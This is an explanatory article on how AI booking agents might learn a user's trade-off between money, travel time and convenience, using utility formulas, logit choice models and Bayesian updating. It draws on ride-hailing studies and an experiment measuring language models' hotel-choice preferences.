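# How AI agents learn what a user would trade between money, time and convenience

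## The choice an agent makes for its user

A delegated agent is an AI system that takes actions such as booking or paying on a person's behalf. It has to decide how much of the person's money to spend to save them time or trouble, which people usually don't specify in their request. A person's trade-off preference is how much of one good thing they would give up for another. Transport economists have long estimated these preferences for whole populations to judge whether a new road or railway is worth its cost. An agent needs an estimate for one person, and often has very little information to base it on.

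Suppose Ana asks her agent to get her from Denver to Chicago, and it finds two flights. Flight A costs $180 and takes 6 hours. Flight B costs $260 and takes 3 hours. B costs $80 more and saves 3 hours, so it is worth buying only if an hour is worth more than $80/3 = $26.67 to Ana. Neither her request nor the flight listings include how much an hour is worth to her, so the agent can't determine from them which flight to buy.

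### Putting a price on an hour

Utility is a number that ranks options by how much a person prefers them, with higher numbers for better options. For a flight, a simple version treats everything as a cost in dollars:

utility = −(price + value of time × hours)

The value of time is the money a person would pay to save one hour in a given situation. The sum inside the brackets is the fare plus the hours converted into money, which transport economists call the generalised cost of a journey. The minus sign is there because Ana would like a lower fare and fewer hours of travel.

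Writing v for Ana's value of time, flight A has a utility of −(180 + 6v) and flight B has −(260 + 3v). The two are equal when 3v = 80, which gives the $26.67 again. On either side of that figure the answer flips:

| If an hour is worth | A costs her in total | B costs her in total | Better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $300 | $320 | A, by $20 |
| $26.67 | $340 | $340 | No difference |
| $40 | $420 | $380 | B, by $40 |

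Only the differences between the two flights affect their ranking, so the agent can ignore whatever they share. A $50 taxi from the airport, for example, would add the same amount to both totals. The formula also puts the same dollar value on the sixth hour of a journey as on the first. This simplification fails for someone who will miss a meeting if she lands an hour late.

People also care about convenience, so a fuller formula adds terms for it. Each term is an amount of money, such as what Ana would pay to avoid a layover or to be able to cancel for free. Suppose flight A had a layover that she would pay $30 to avoid, and B flew direct. The extra $80 for B would then save 3 hours and avoid the layover, so B would be the better choice for anyone whose time is worth more than $16.67 an hour. Suppose instead that the airline let her cancel A for free but not B, and that she would pay $15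 for that option. The threshold would then rise to $31.67. Leaving these terms out distorts the estimate of v. An agent that overlooks the layover will mistake Ana's dislike of changing planes for a dislike of long journeys, and will then overpay for speed on routes where every flight is direct.

These amounts are all examples of willingness to pay, which is the most a person would pay for a product or for an improvement in it. The value of time is willingness to pay for an hour saved. Willingness to pay is easy to confuse with price. If Ana's hour is worth $40, she would pay up to $120 for the three hours that B saves. The airline charges $80 for them, so she comes out $40 ahead. Someone who sees only the $80 payment can tell that she was willing to pay at least that much, but not how much more.

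For travel during working hours, the traveler's wage is an obvious estimate of what an hour is worth, since an employer who pays someone $40 an hour has reason to pay about $40 to save an hour of that person's travel. Nobody pays Ana for her free time, so anyone who wants to know what it is worth to her has to look at what she does or ask her.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chose. If Ana sees both flights and buys B, her choice implies that she values an hour at $26.67 or more, while buying A implies $26.67 or less. Each choice sets only a lower or an upper limit, so narrowing the range takes several choices at different prices. A traveller who buys B, and on the next trip refuses to pay $120 extra to save three hours, values an hour at somewhere between $26.67 and $40. This assumes that she is perfectly consistent and that her situation didn't change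 between the trips. Real people are less consistent, so researchers use statistical tools such as the logit choice model, a formula that turns differences in utility into probabilities of choosing each option.

A stated preference is one that a person reports, either in words ("I'd pay a bit more not to lose the afternoon") or by answering a hypothetical choice. Hypothetical choices are useful because the person asking can set the prices. An agent that already knows Ana's value of time lies between $26.67 and $40 an hour could ask whether she would pay $33 to save an hour, and her answer would cut the range roughly in half. She might not face a real choice that informative for years. But people don't have to spend any money when they answer, so their answers may not match what they would do. Someone who likes to think of herself as frugal can turn down a hypothetical $33 charge and then pay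 the same amount to save an hour at the airport.

### What changes when the agent does the buying

A recommender offers a list of options and leaves the person to choose. *Booking.com Debuts Agentic AI Innovations* describes one example, Booking.com's app inside ChatGPT, where people browse places to stay within the chat, then move to Booking.com's own platform to select a room and book it. If a recommender gets Ana's value of time wrong, it lists flight A above flight B, but she loses only a few seconds because she reads one line further down and buys B anyway.

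An agent that buys the ticket removes that check. It commits money, some of which may be non-refundable, and it may never show Ana the flights it rejected. She sees a confirmation for a $180 flight to Chicago, which looks reasonable, so she has little reason to look for another.

Writing about AI travel booking in *Seeking Value*, Mills (2026) reports a similar distinction drawn by Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to booking platforms. Jordan thinks people need to trust an assistant far more once it is spending their money, and he compares their hesitation to reluctance to let a self-driving car take the wheel. This is hard to dispute, although he has software to sell and was speaking in a series presented by one of Travelport's suppliers.

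Delegation also makes Ana's purchase history weaker evidence of her preferences, because it records the agent's guesses instead of her own choices. Suppose the agent buys her the slow, cheap flight five times in a row and she never objects. Those purchases mainly show how the agent chooses. Her silence adds little evidence, since she may not have known that a faster flight existed. Treating the purchases as revealed preference would therefore overstate the evidence that she puts a low value on her time.

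### What agents can book in late 2026

Agents can now book much of a trip, but they can't always book the flights. At the end of September 2026 the co-founders of the travel search site Kayak launched Lola, an assistant backed by Booking Holdings, the parent company of Booking.com. Lola shows live prices and takes bookings for hotels, restaurants, events and activities inside the conversation, according to Motta (2026), in *Lola, i co-founder di Kayak lanciano un assistente AI*. It is less clear whether it also buys flights. On a page from before the launch, Lola's *What members get*, the company lists flights among the things its product covers, but further down says only that Lola "recommends" them. Meta's agent Muse does book flights, according to 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026). But airlines can refuse to deal with agents. In November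 United Airlines changed its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they buy a ticket, to prohibit the use of AI agents to make or modify a ticket or to buy any other product. The contract's definition of an agent, which Schlappig (2026) quotes in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so the ban holds even if Ana clicks the last button herself. United cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Agents may still show United's fares to a customer, according to Rijo (2026), in *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades*.

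How long such barriers will last is uncertain. Southern (2026) reported in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* that United's terms require written permission for AI agents. The airline can therefore still admit the agents it wants. Jordan told Mills that other airlines have also begun to limit traffic from AI systems, but that he expects these limits to be temporary.

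While airlines' restrictions on agents last, they affect the trade-off itself. Suppose flight B is United's and flight A belongs to an airline that accepts agents. Ana's agent can buy A in seconds, but with B it has to hand the purchase back to her. The few minutes she then spends typing in her card details are a small inconvenience that belongs in the utility formula with the layover and the cancellation terms. An agent that favours purchases it can complete on its own would treat that inconvenience as decisive and buy A, for a reason that has almost nothing to do with what Ana's time is worth.

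### Why this is an alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, including what they leave unsaid. Ana's case is a small, clear example. She asked to get to Chicago, and both flights get her there, so an agent that buys A has done what she asked. But if her hour is worth $40, the agent has left her $40 worse off than if it had bought B.

24matins repeats a law firm's account of a more ordinary error, in which an AI concierge booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller who was going to Naples, Italy. That outcome is worse than anything likely to happen to Ana. But the traveller, or a developer testing for the error, can compare the request with the booking and see that they don't match, while Ana's case has no such mismatch.

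Booking systems force an agent to clear up some kinds of vagueness, but not a missing value of time. A request for a trip to New York has to turn into specific dates and an available seat before anyone can confirm it, and a request to book "within company policy", an example from Mills, raises the question of whose policy. A reservation goes through without a value of time because the airline will sell either ticket. By buying A, the agent has acted as if Ana's hour were worth less than $26.67, whether or not anyone designed it to put a value on her time.

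Neither flight is a safe default. The cheaper one leaves Ana $40 worse off than the faster one if an hour of her time is worth $40, and the faster one leaves her $50 worse off if an hour is worth only $10. An agent that buys the cheaper flight to be careful with her money is still guessing how much she values her time.

If an agent misjudges the value of Ana's time, it will probably make the same mistake on later trips. Random errors would partly cancel out over many bookings, but a wrong estimate pushes every close decision in the same direction. The loss on a single trip is only $40, which seems too small to call an alignment problem. Over twenty trips like this one, though, an agent that always bought A would save her $1,600 in fares and take 60 more hours of her time. At $40 an hour, that is a net loss of $800, even though no single booking would look wrong.

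An agent that can search every fare in the world in a second still needs some evidence of what an hour is worth to Ana. More capable models may well infer more from the same thin evidence, but they can't do without it. Ana could tell the agent herself, but most people would probably struggle to put a value on an hour of their time, even to the nearest ten dollars. If she has to work it out before every booking, she is doing a good part of the job she wanted to hand over.

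## Why a fixed rule does not fit

Ana could do that work once by giving her agent a short standing rule, such as "buy the cheapest flight". But the rule would stay the same even though the value of an hour changes from trip to trip.

### Four rules on three trips

Say Ana flies from Denver to Chicago three times in a year, and each time the agent finds the same two flights as before, A for $180 and B for $260. On the first trip she has a client meeting to prepare for, and an hour is worth $60 to her. The second is an ordinary trip with nothing urgent before or after it, and an hour is worth $30. The third is the start of a holiday, and she has a good book and is in no hurry, so an hour is worth only $15.

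B saves 3 hours and costs $80 more than A, so it is better for her by 3v − 80 dollars, where v is again the value of an hour. That makes B better by $100 for the client meeting and $10 for the ordinary trip, but worse by $35 for the holiday.

The entries below compare four rules on these trips. Each entry shows the flight the agent buys and how much worse it is for Ana than the other flight, a loss that decision theorists call regret. For the third rule, we assume that A makes a stop and B doesn't, and that Ana minds the stop only for the time it takes, which the 6 hours already include.

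| Rule | Client meeting ($60 an hour) | Ordinary trip ($30) | Holiday ($15) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheapest | A, loses $100 | A, loses $10 | A, no loss | $110 |
| Spend at most $250 | A, loses $100 | A, loses $10 | A, no loss | $110 |
| Always fly direct | B, no loss | B, no loss | B, loses $35 | $35 |
| Count an hour as $30 | B, no loss | B, no loss | B, loses $35 | $35 |

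The last rule does no better than "always fly direct", even though it uses the utility formula and its value of time is exactly right for one of the three trips. That value, $30, is above the $26.67 threshold, so the agent buys B every time. The average of Ana's three values, $35, is also above the threshold and would give the same result. No single value of time can get her B for the meeting and A for the holiday.

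The two $35 rules give different results when prices change. If B cost $460, an agent following "always fly direct" would pay $280 extra to save three hours. That is about $93 an hour, more than Ana's time is worth even before a client meeting, and she would lose $525 over the three trips. Under the $30 rule, the agent would switch to A and she would lose nothing. The spending cap is the most fragile rule, because it rules out both flights if their fares go up by $100 in a busy week.

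The best rule also depends on how Ana travels. In a year with one client meeting, one ordinary trip and eight holidays, "buy the cheapest" would still lose $110, while "always fly direct" would lose $280. To pick the right rule, she would need to know roughly what time and convenience are worth to her and how often she takes each kind of trip, but a rule appeals mostly because it would save her from thinking about these things.

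### How much real values vary

Ana's values differ by a factor of four, but they are only an illustration. A single number would serve most people well enough if real values barely varied, but two large studies of car rides suggest that they vary a lot. Both studies measure what people pay to avoid minutes of waiting for a car, so they are more useful as evidence of how much values vary than as a source of dollar figures for hours on a plane.

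In *The Value of Time in the United States*, Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020) report two experiments with the ride-hailing company Lyft, covering 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million sessions (uses of the app in which a customer sees a price and a wait). In the first experiment, they randomly assigned customers in nine cities to see normal, higher or lower prices, and normal or longer waits. Lyft made the longer waits real by taking the nearest drivers out of the queue, which added about 1.6 minutes to an average wait of 3.1 minutes. Random assignment makes it possible to separate the effects of price and wait on customers, which is hard to do with ordinary data because both rise when many people want a ride.

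A 1% longer wait cut ride requests by about 0.043%, and a 1% higher price cut them by about 0.594%. A 1% longer wait therefore put off as many customers as a price rise of roughly 0.07% (0.043/0.594). At the average wait and the average fare of $13.83, customers treated about 1.8 seconds of waiting like one extra cent, which comes to $19.38 an hour.

The value varied widely around that average from one occasion to another. It was above $24 in weekday rush hours. It was $26.56 when it snowed, compared with $19.04 in dry weather, and about 20% higher downtown than in the suburbs. It was nearly $20 on weekdays and around $18 on weekends, although that gap was not consistently significant. Some of these differences could come from differences in who was riding rather than in their reasons for riding. Goldszmidt and colleagues still found the rush-hour difference after correcting for this, but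 the downtown difference may come partly from the kind of people who ride there.

The second experiment left prices unchanged and added at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds to the wait. Its results, combined with the price data from the first, showed that people would pay more to avoid an extra minute the longer they were already waiting. A fixed rule like "$30 an hour" can therefore be wrong even within a single occasion.

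These are all averages over large groups. A weekday rush hour includes people about to miss a flight and people on their way to the gym, so individual rides must differ more than the group averages do. But Lyft's customers faced a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which makes it hard to estimate a value for each person.

Liftago, a ride-hailing app in Prague, offers a better view of individuals because its passengers choose from a menu. When someone requests a ride, the app typically asks four nearby drivers to bid. The passenger sees each bid's price, waiting time, car and driver rating, then accepts one bid or none. Depending on the time of day, between 58% and 70% of these auctions let the passenger pay more to wait less. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids from this system.

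The researchers calculated the value of time from a logit choice model, which estimates how much each dollar and each minute of waiting lowers the utility of an offer. Dividing the weight on a minute by the weight on a dollar gives the value of a minute. If a minute lowered a passenger's utility by 0.23 and a dollar by 1, a minute would be worth 23 cents and an hour $13.80. Drivers may bid more when passengers are keen, which would make passengers seem less sensitive to price than they are. To deal with this, the researchers relied on the fact that some drivers habitually bid more than others, and that which drivers are nearby is close to random. Because the same passengers used the service repeatedly, the researchers could also estimate separate weights for each of them.

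On average, passengers valued an hour at about $14. Buchholz and colleagues split them by whether they were more or less sensitive than the median to price and to waiting. Those more sensitive to price and less sensitive to waiting valued an hour at $4.91, while those with the opposite pattern valued it at $22.76, nearly five times as much. The average varied far less by time of day, from $12.50 in the evening to $16.09 around midday. In an earlier version, *The Value of Time* (2020), Buchholz, Doval and colleagues attributed 78% of the variation to differences between people, 10% to places and 9% to the time of day.

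The Prague data can't show that an agent needs only one good number per person, such as $30 for Ana, because the time of day is a poor stand-in for the occasion. Ana's 9 a.m. ride to a client and her 9 a.m. ride to a museum would go into the same average. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates average over urgent and relaxed trips, and they suggest looking at rides that end just before the hour, when people are more likely to have an appointment. So we can't infer much from the 9% figure about how much Ana's value changes between a meeting and a holiday.

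The study is strong evidence against using one number for everyone. An agent that valued every passenger's time at $14 an hour would pay an extra $1 to save five minutes. Those five minutes are worth about $1.90 to someone in the group that values time at $22.76 an hour, but only 41 cents to someone in the $4.91 group. If the extra charge were $1.50, the agent would refuse it for both passengers, even though the first would find it worth paying.

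Governments do use fixed values. The US Department of Transportation values an hour of personal travel at half the hourly wage. Goldszmidt and colleagues think this is too low, but they also recommend a fixed rule for planners who lack detailed data, 75% of the average wage after tax. Planners have better reason than an agent to use a fixed value, because a new road serves thousands of people at once and they mainly need the average to be right. Even so, when Buchholz and colleagues worked out what delays from road works cost drivers in Prague, a uniform value was off by up to about 90%, depending on where and when the road closed. When an agent books for Ana alone, opposite errors for other travellers do not make up for an error in the value it uses for her.

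### What decides when a rule leaves several options open

A rule can also fail by allowing more than one option. If both fares drop by $20, A costs $160 and B costs $240, and "at most $250" allows either. The agent still has to buy one of them. If it runs on a language model, the decision may depend on the model's tendency to pick one kind of option over another when it has no instructions about which to prefer.

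*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured this taste in 28 language models from 8 developers. Each model got 3,600 hotel tasks, half with two hotels to choose from and half with three. The tasks used 179 real hotels in New York, priced from $45 to $1,650 a night. The prompt asked the model to book a room for one night and reply with only a letter. It gave no budget or information about the guest, so any pattern in the answers had to come from the model.

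He used the same kind of logit choice model that researchers apply to human shoppers. For a pair of hotels, a simplified version is:

log-odds of choosing the first hotel = c − b × (ln p₁ − ln p₂) + g × (r₁ − r₂) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing the first hotel divided by the chance of choosing the second. Here p is the nightly price, r is the guest review score out of ten, and b and g are the model's weights on price and reviews. The dots stand for similar terms for other features, such as stars, breakfast and free cancellation, and c measures any tendency to pick the first hotel because of its position. Kireyev could separate that tendency from real preferences because he showed every set of hotels in two orders and varied details such as the price each time a pair came up.

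The weights then give a willingness to pay. One more review point adds g to a hotel's utility, and one more dollar on a $250 room subtracts about b/250, because price enters as a logarithm. A review point is therefore worth about 250 × g/b dollars. On one subset of the tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini had weights of 3.69 on reviews (g) and 4.34 on price (b), which makes a point worth a little over $212. A model that chooses consistently has large weights on everything, but dividing g by b cancels out their overall size and leaves only the trade-off.

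Five of the 28 models, all small, picked the hotel listed first between 88% and 100% of the time, so their choices showed no usable preferences. A booking site could largely determine what such an agent buys by changing the order of its listings.

Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the amount a model would pay for a review point ranged from $68 for Google's Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, a 16-fold spread. The amount also varied within a model family, from $107 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. If a company moved Ana's agent to a smaller model to save on running costs, the agent could book different hotels for her under the same rule.

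All 20 models would pay more for a review point than people seem to. Kireyev converted estimates from studies of human bookings and hotel prices to the same scale, and most fell between zero and about $60. He warns that those studies measured somewhat different things and that nobody has yet given his tasks to people. He also points out that people, unlike the models, book with their own money.

Vague instructions didn't reliably fix this. Telling six of the models that they were booking for a value-conscious client made all six willing to pay more for quality relative to price, and Gemma2 9B went from $70 a point to $215. Perhaps the models took "value" to mean a good hotel for the money, which is a fair reading. But someone who added that line hoping to spend less would have made the models willing to spend more. Letting models reason before answering lowered the figure in all five tested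 this way, and for Phi-4 Mini it fell from $1,020 to $147.

These results come from simple prompts about New York hotels, without the tools and longer conversations that a real booking agent would have. They show how models choose when the user has given no guidance, and an agent that knew Ana's history might behave quite differently. In Kireyev's data, the more capable models chose more consistently, but capability had no clear relation to what they preferred. I therefore expect the newer, stronger models now available to choose more consistently, but not to match Ana's preferences any better.

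### Why adding clauses doesn't finish the rule

Ana can improve her rule by extending it to "Fly direct for work and take the cheapest flight otherwise", which gets her B for the client meeting and A for the holiday. If her ordinary trip is a private one, she loses $10 on that trip and nothing on the other two, which is less than she loses with any of the four rules in the table.

Then Ana's sister gets married in Chicago. The trip is private, so the agent buys the slow flight, even though the wedding is a firmer deadline than any client meeting. The flight home from a client meeting counts as work, so the agent pays for a direct one, but Ana may be in no more of a hurry than on holiday. She can add a clause to the rule for each of these cases, but others will come up. Ten yes-or-no facts about a trip, such as whether she is travelling with a child or has a bag to check, make 1,024 possible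 combinations.

Economists know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do, and what they get for it, in every situation that could arise. Real contracts are never complete, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* lists some of the reasons: people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and working out and writing down every case takes a lot of work. The paper describes similar problems in AI, where designers make errors, some of what people value is hard to measure, and engineering takes time and money. It credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with connecting incomplete contracts to the problem of aligning AI with human values. On their account, an instruction to an AI system is like a contract with gaps, and designers should expect those gaps rather than hope to eliminate them all.

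People routinely work under incomplete contracts with few problems. Notes published by the Foresight Institute from a talk by Gillian Hadfield give the example of a robot that carries boxes across a room. Its designer can't list everything that might be in the way. A person hired to carry the boxes walks around obstacles the contract never mentions, because they understand that this is part of the job. Law and custom supply many such implied terms. The hope is that AI systems can learn to fill gaps similarly.

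This helps Ana's agent only up to a point. A sensible human assistant told to "buy the cheapest flight" wouldn't book one that landed after the wedding, and a good language model probably wouldn't either, because it's general knowledge that nearly everyone wants to arrive in time for a sister's wedding. But the choice between A and B depends on whether an hour of Ana's time on an ordinary trip is worth $20 or $30, which general knowledge doesn't reveal. A human assistant would have to learn that from working with her.

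If Ana kept adding clauses to her rule, setting an amount for each deadline, companion and purpose, she would end up with something close to the utility formula, with the numbers filled in by hand. She might as well have the agent [estimate a value for each occasion] from evidence.

### The case for rules

Rules have advantages, though, and an agent that estimates Ana's preferences loses some of them, including predictability. If her rule is "buy the cheapest", she knows before she asks that she will get the slow flight, and she can override the rule when she has a client to meet. With a learned estimate, she may not know which flight the agent will buy until the ticket arrives.

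A rule is also easy to check. Kireyev gives the ease of verifying a user's constraints as one reason to expect agents to take over hotel booking early. Anyone can see from a $260 receipt that the booking exceeded a $250 limit, but not whether B was worth the extra $80 to Ana that day.

The third advantage is that sellers have less information about their customers. A seller who knows how much a customer would pay to save time can charge accordingly. Buchholz and colleagues simulated this for Liftago, assuming that the company set all fares itself, based on each passenger's estimated weights on price and waiting. Consumer surplus, the value passengers get from their rides beyond what they pay, was about 35% lower than in the actual auctions.

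Most of that loss had little to do with personal data. Passenger surplus fell by about 33% when Liftago set the fares without tailoring them, because the company could then use its market power. Tailoring the fares reduced the remaining surplus by only about 2.5%, and it left 62.5% of passengers better off because the company cut prices for people who would otherwise have stayed away. The passengers who cared least about price and waiting lost about half of their surplus to tailoring. Ana might well look like one of them to an airline before a client meeting, but an agent that always buys the cheapest flight gives the airline no reason to think so.

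Some rules are easier to manipulate than others, however. If airlines learn that many agents have a limit of $250, they have a reason to charge $249. Kireyev found that a few models hardly reacted to price up to about $200 and then avoided higher prices, as if they had a limit of their own, and he notes that sellers could exploit such thresholds. An airline can exploit "buy the cheapest" by taking the checked bag out of the fare to get to the top of the list. A spending cap still limits the damage. Without one, an agent that wrongly concluded that Ana's time was worth $300 an hour would pay up to $900 extra to save three hours. This is a good reason to keep a hard price limit even when the agent estimates everything else.

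Whether Ana should prefer an estimate to a rule depends on how often the estimate leads to the wrong flight. A mistake costs her $100 on the client meeting, $10 on the ordinary trip and $35 on the holiday, or $145 if the agent gets all three wrong. The best fixed rules lose $35 over the three trips. If the agent is equally likely to go wrong on each trip, it loses less than that on average as long as it picks the wrong flight less than about 24% of the time (35/145). At one mistake in ten, it would lose $14.50 on average. But the loss also depends on which trips it gets wrong. An agent that always chose correctly for the ordinary trip and the holiday but mistook every second client meeting for a holiday would lose $50 on average, and Ana would be better off telling it to always book direct flights.

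## Estimating the trade-off from past choices

An agent can start estimating what an hour is worth to Ana from a single flight she chose herself. Suppose that before she had an agent, she saw flights A and B and bought B. Her purchase suggests that an hour was worth at least $26.67 to her, but she may have misread a departure time or simply liked B's airline. An agent that treated every purchase as proof would eventually rule out the right answer. It is safer to calculate how likely she was to buy B under each value of time the agent considers possible, then shift the agent's beliefs towards the values that made her purchase likely.

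### The logit choice model

The logit choice model supplies those probabilities. For two flights, it is:

probability of choosing B = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (v × hours saved − extra price)))

v is the value of time, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The inner bracket is how much better B is for Ana, in dollars, which is 3v − 80 for the two flights to Chicago. When it equals zero, the flights are equally good for her and the probability is one half.

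The number a describes how consistently Ana chooses the better flight. If a is zero, she picks each flight half the time, and if it is very large, she always buys the better one, however small its advantage. At 0.05 per dollar, the value used in all of Ana's examples here, she picks a flight that is $20 better for her 73% of the time and one that is $100 better 99% of the time.

In the model behind this formula, each flight has a utility that the agent can calculate from the listing, plus an error term for everything else that sways Ana, and she buys the flight with the higher total. If the error terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, the formula gives the exact probability that she buys B. With three or more flights, the probability that she buys a given one is exp(a × its utility) divided by the sum of that quantity over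 all the flights.

### Updating on one purchase

Suppose the agent is learning only about Ana's ordinary trips. It starts by assigning a one-third probability to each of $15, $30 and $60 as the value to her of an hour on such a trip. These starting probabilities are its prior, which has to come from somewhere other than her choices. The updated probabilities after it sees her buy B are its posterior.

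| Value of an hour | Prior | B's advantage to her | Probability of choosing B | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 0.333 | −$35 | 0.148 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| $30 | 0.333 | $10 | 0.622 | 0.207 | 0.353 |
| $60 | 0.333 | $100 | 0.993 | 0.331 | 0.563 |

The agent then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each prior by the probability of what Ana did, then divides by the total (0.588) so that the results add up to one. The agent's average estimate, which weights each value by its probability, rises from $35 to about $46. If Ana had bought A instead, the average would have fallen to about $20.

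Ana values an hour at $30 on her ordinary trips, so her purchase has moved the estimate further from the true value. The arithmetic is still correct. Someone who values an hour at $60 would almost certainly buy B, while someone who values it at $30 would buy it only 62% of the time, so buying B is stronger evidence for $60.

A second choice can correct this. On her next ordinary trip, the faster flight again saves three hours but costs $120 more than the slower one, and she takes the slower one. The agent uses its posterior from the first choice as the prior for the second, and its probabilities become 0.206, 0.726 and 0.067, with an average of about $29. That is still above $26.67, so the agent would buy B for her at the original prices, which is right for an ordinary trip.

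The same procedure works with more features. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a simulated user has fixed weights on departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, an ideal Bayesian assistant recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user wanted, and updates its beliefs about all four weights. Even this assistant doesn't always predict the user's choice, because a few choices aren't enough to determine four weights. If one of the five choices is random, its beliefs mostly recover by the last round, but three random choices leave it much less certain.

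### Why the ratio of two coefficients gives dollars per hour

Buchholz and colleagues got their dollar values for Prague by dividing the weight, or coefficient, on time by the one on price. Ana's ordinary trips show why that works. Suppose the utility of a flight is:

utility = −(0.05 × price + 1.5 × hours)

An extra hour lowers her utility by 1.5 units, and a $30 fare cut raises it by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 units, which offsets the loss. Her value of time is therefore 1.5/0.05 = $30 an hour.

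The overall size of the coefficients cancels out, as it did for the language models booking hotels. That size means little on its own, because choices alone can't separate the scale of someone's utility from the amount of randomness in their behaviour, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. Researchers therefore fix one of them by convention. When the error terms have a standard size, the price coefficient equals *a* in the formula for *B*.

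An agent should be careful about applying a price coefficient estimated from one kind of purchase to another. In Prague, where a ride cost about $10, the coefficient averaged about 1.1 per dollar, so an offer $1 better for a passenger was three times as likely to be chosen. An agent that applied the same coefficient to flights would treat a $20 difference as decisive and infer far too much from a single ticket purchase.

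The agent can add a term for each other feature and divide that term's coefficient by the price coefficient to convert it into dollars too. For example, Liftago's passengers would pay about 64 cents more for a luxury car than for a basic one. For layovers, the agent adds a term that applies only to flights with a stop. For departure time, it might add a fixed penalty for every hour a flight leaves before 9 a.m.

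These terms affect what the agent can conclude about time. If flight A had a layover that Ana would pay $30 to avoid, she would have had two reasons to buy B, and the average estimate of her value of time would rise to $40 instead of $46.

The agent usually has to use the same choices to learn what the user would pay to avoid a layover, but it can't if the faster flight is always the direct one. Suppose every fast flight Ana has seen saved her three hours and one layover. A traveller who values an hour at $30 and doesn't mind layovers would pay up to $90 more for the faster flight, and so would one who values an hour at $20 and would pay $30 to avoid a layover. The agent can't tell which of these describes Ana, however many such choices it sees. It could find out by seeing her choose between a slow direct flight and a fast one with a stop.

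### Which choices carry the most information

If B had cost only $10 more than A, nearly anyone would have bought it, and Ana's purchase would have raised the average estimate only from $35 to $36. Turning B down would have lowered the estimate to about $17, but the agent should expect that only about once in 18 times. The agent learns most from a choice when the break-even price falls among the values it considers likely, because those values would then lead to different purchases.

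Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown number. For a logit choice between two flights, the information about the value of time is:

information = (a × hours saved)² × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the probability that the person chooses B, given their true value of time. P × (1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which happens when the person's value of time equals the break-even price. Ana values her time at $30 an hour, so her choice between A and B gives 94% of the maximum possible information. The same choice gives less than 3% for someone who values their time at $60 an hour, because that person would almost always choose B.

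Estimating the value of time from past choices is slow even when prices are ideal. With three hours at stake and a at 0.05, one perfectly priced choice would give an estimate with a standard error, a measure of typical error, of about $13 an hour. Reducing that to about $3 would take 16 such choices, or four years for someone who takes four ordinary trips a year. Airlines don't set fares to reveal how Ana values her time, so her actual choices would usually be less informative than these.

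Smaller purchases may be more informative than they seem. If the user is as sensitive to taxi fares as the average passenger in Prague, a well-priced taxi choice with only five minutes of waiting at stake provides more than a third as much information as a well-priced choice between two flights. She probably also takes taxis more often than planes, although her taxi choices are only indirect evidence about how she chooses flights.

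### What the agent has to record

A receipt for flight B shows that Ana paid $260, but not what she turned down. If A cost $180, the purchase raises the estimate to $46, but if A cost $250, the estimate rises only to $36. If B was the only flight left, the purchase reveals nothing about how she trades money for time. The agent therefore needs a record of every option she saw, with its price, duration, stops and departure time. Options on results pages she never opened shouldn't count as rejected.

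Liftago's records are a good model for this because they include the bids that passengers turned down. About 39% of requests did not become rides. Those count as choices too, since a passenger who turns down four offers has shown that none was worth its price and wait. If Ana looks at A and B and closes the page, the agent should log that as well.

Most purchase histories are much less complete. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tests a method for learning preferences on seven sets of choices. Six come from surveys in which researchers designed the options, so they knew what each person had turned down. The seventh comes from London travel diaries, which record real trips, so its compilers had to work out the routes, times and costs of the kinds of transport each person had not used. An agent that imports Ana's old receipts would similarly have to reconstruct her alternatives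 from historical fares, and guess which of them she had seen.

The record also has to show who made each choice, so that the agent can leave out tickets that it or Ana's employer picked. If the agent fed its own purchases back into the formula, it would become more and more certain of its initial estimate.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of random utility comes from psychology. According to *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that people comparing two things draw a somewhat random score for each and pick the higher. In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden turned such ideas into a practical tool for studying real decisions. He set out the logit version in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

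McFadden tested this method on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway around San Francisco. Before it opened, his team surveyed people and used their existing travel choices to predict how many would switch to it. The team interviewed the same people again in 1975. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. His models predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%.

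He adds that the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The models overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. A planner can accept such errors if the total is right, but an agent that makes them about Ana will book her the wrong trip.

Computer scientists developed a similar method called inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It is used to infer a reward function from behaviour, meaning a score that the behaviour is assumed to maximise. Its original purpose was mainly to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down. It deals with sequences of actions, where each step changes what the person can do next.

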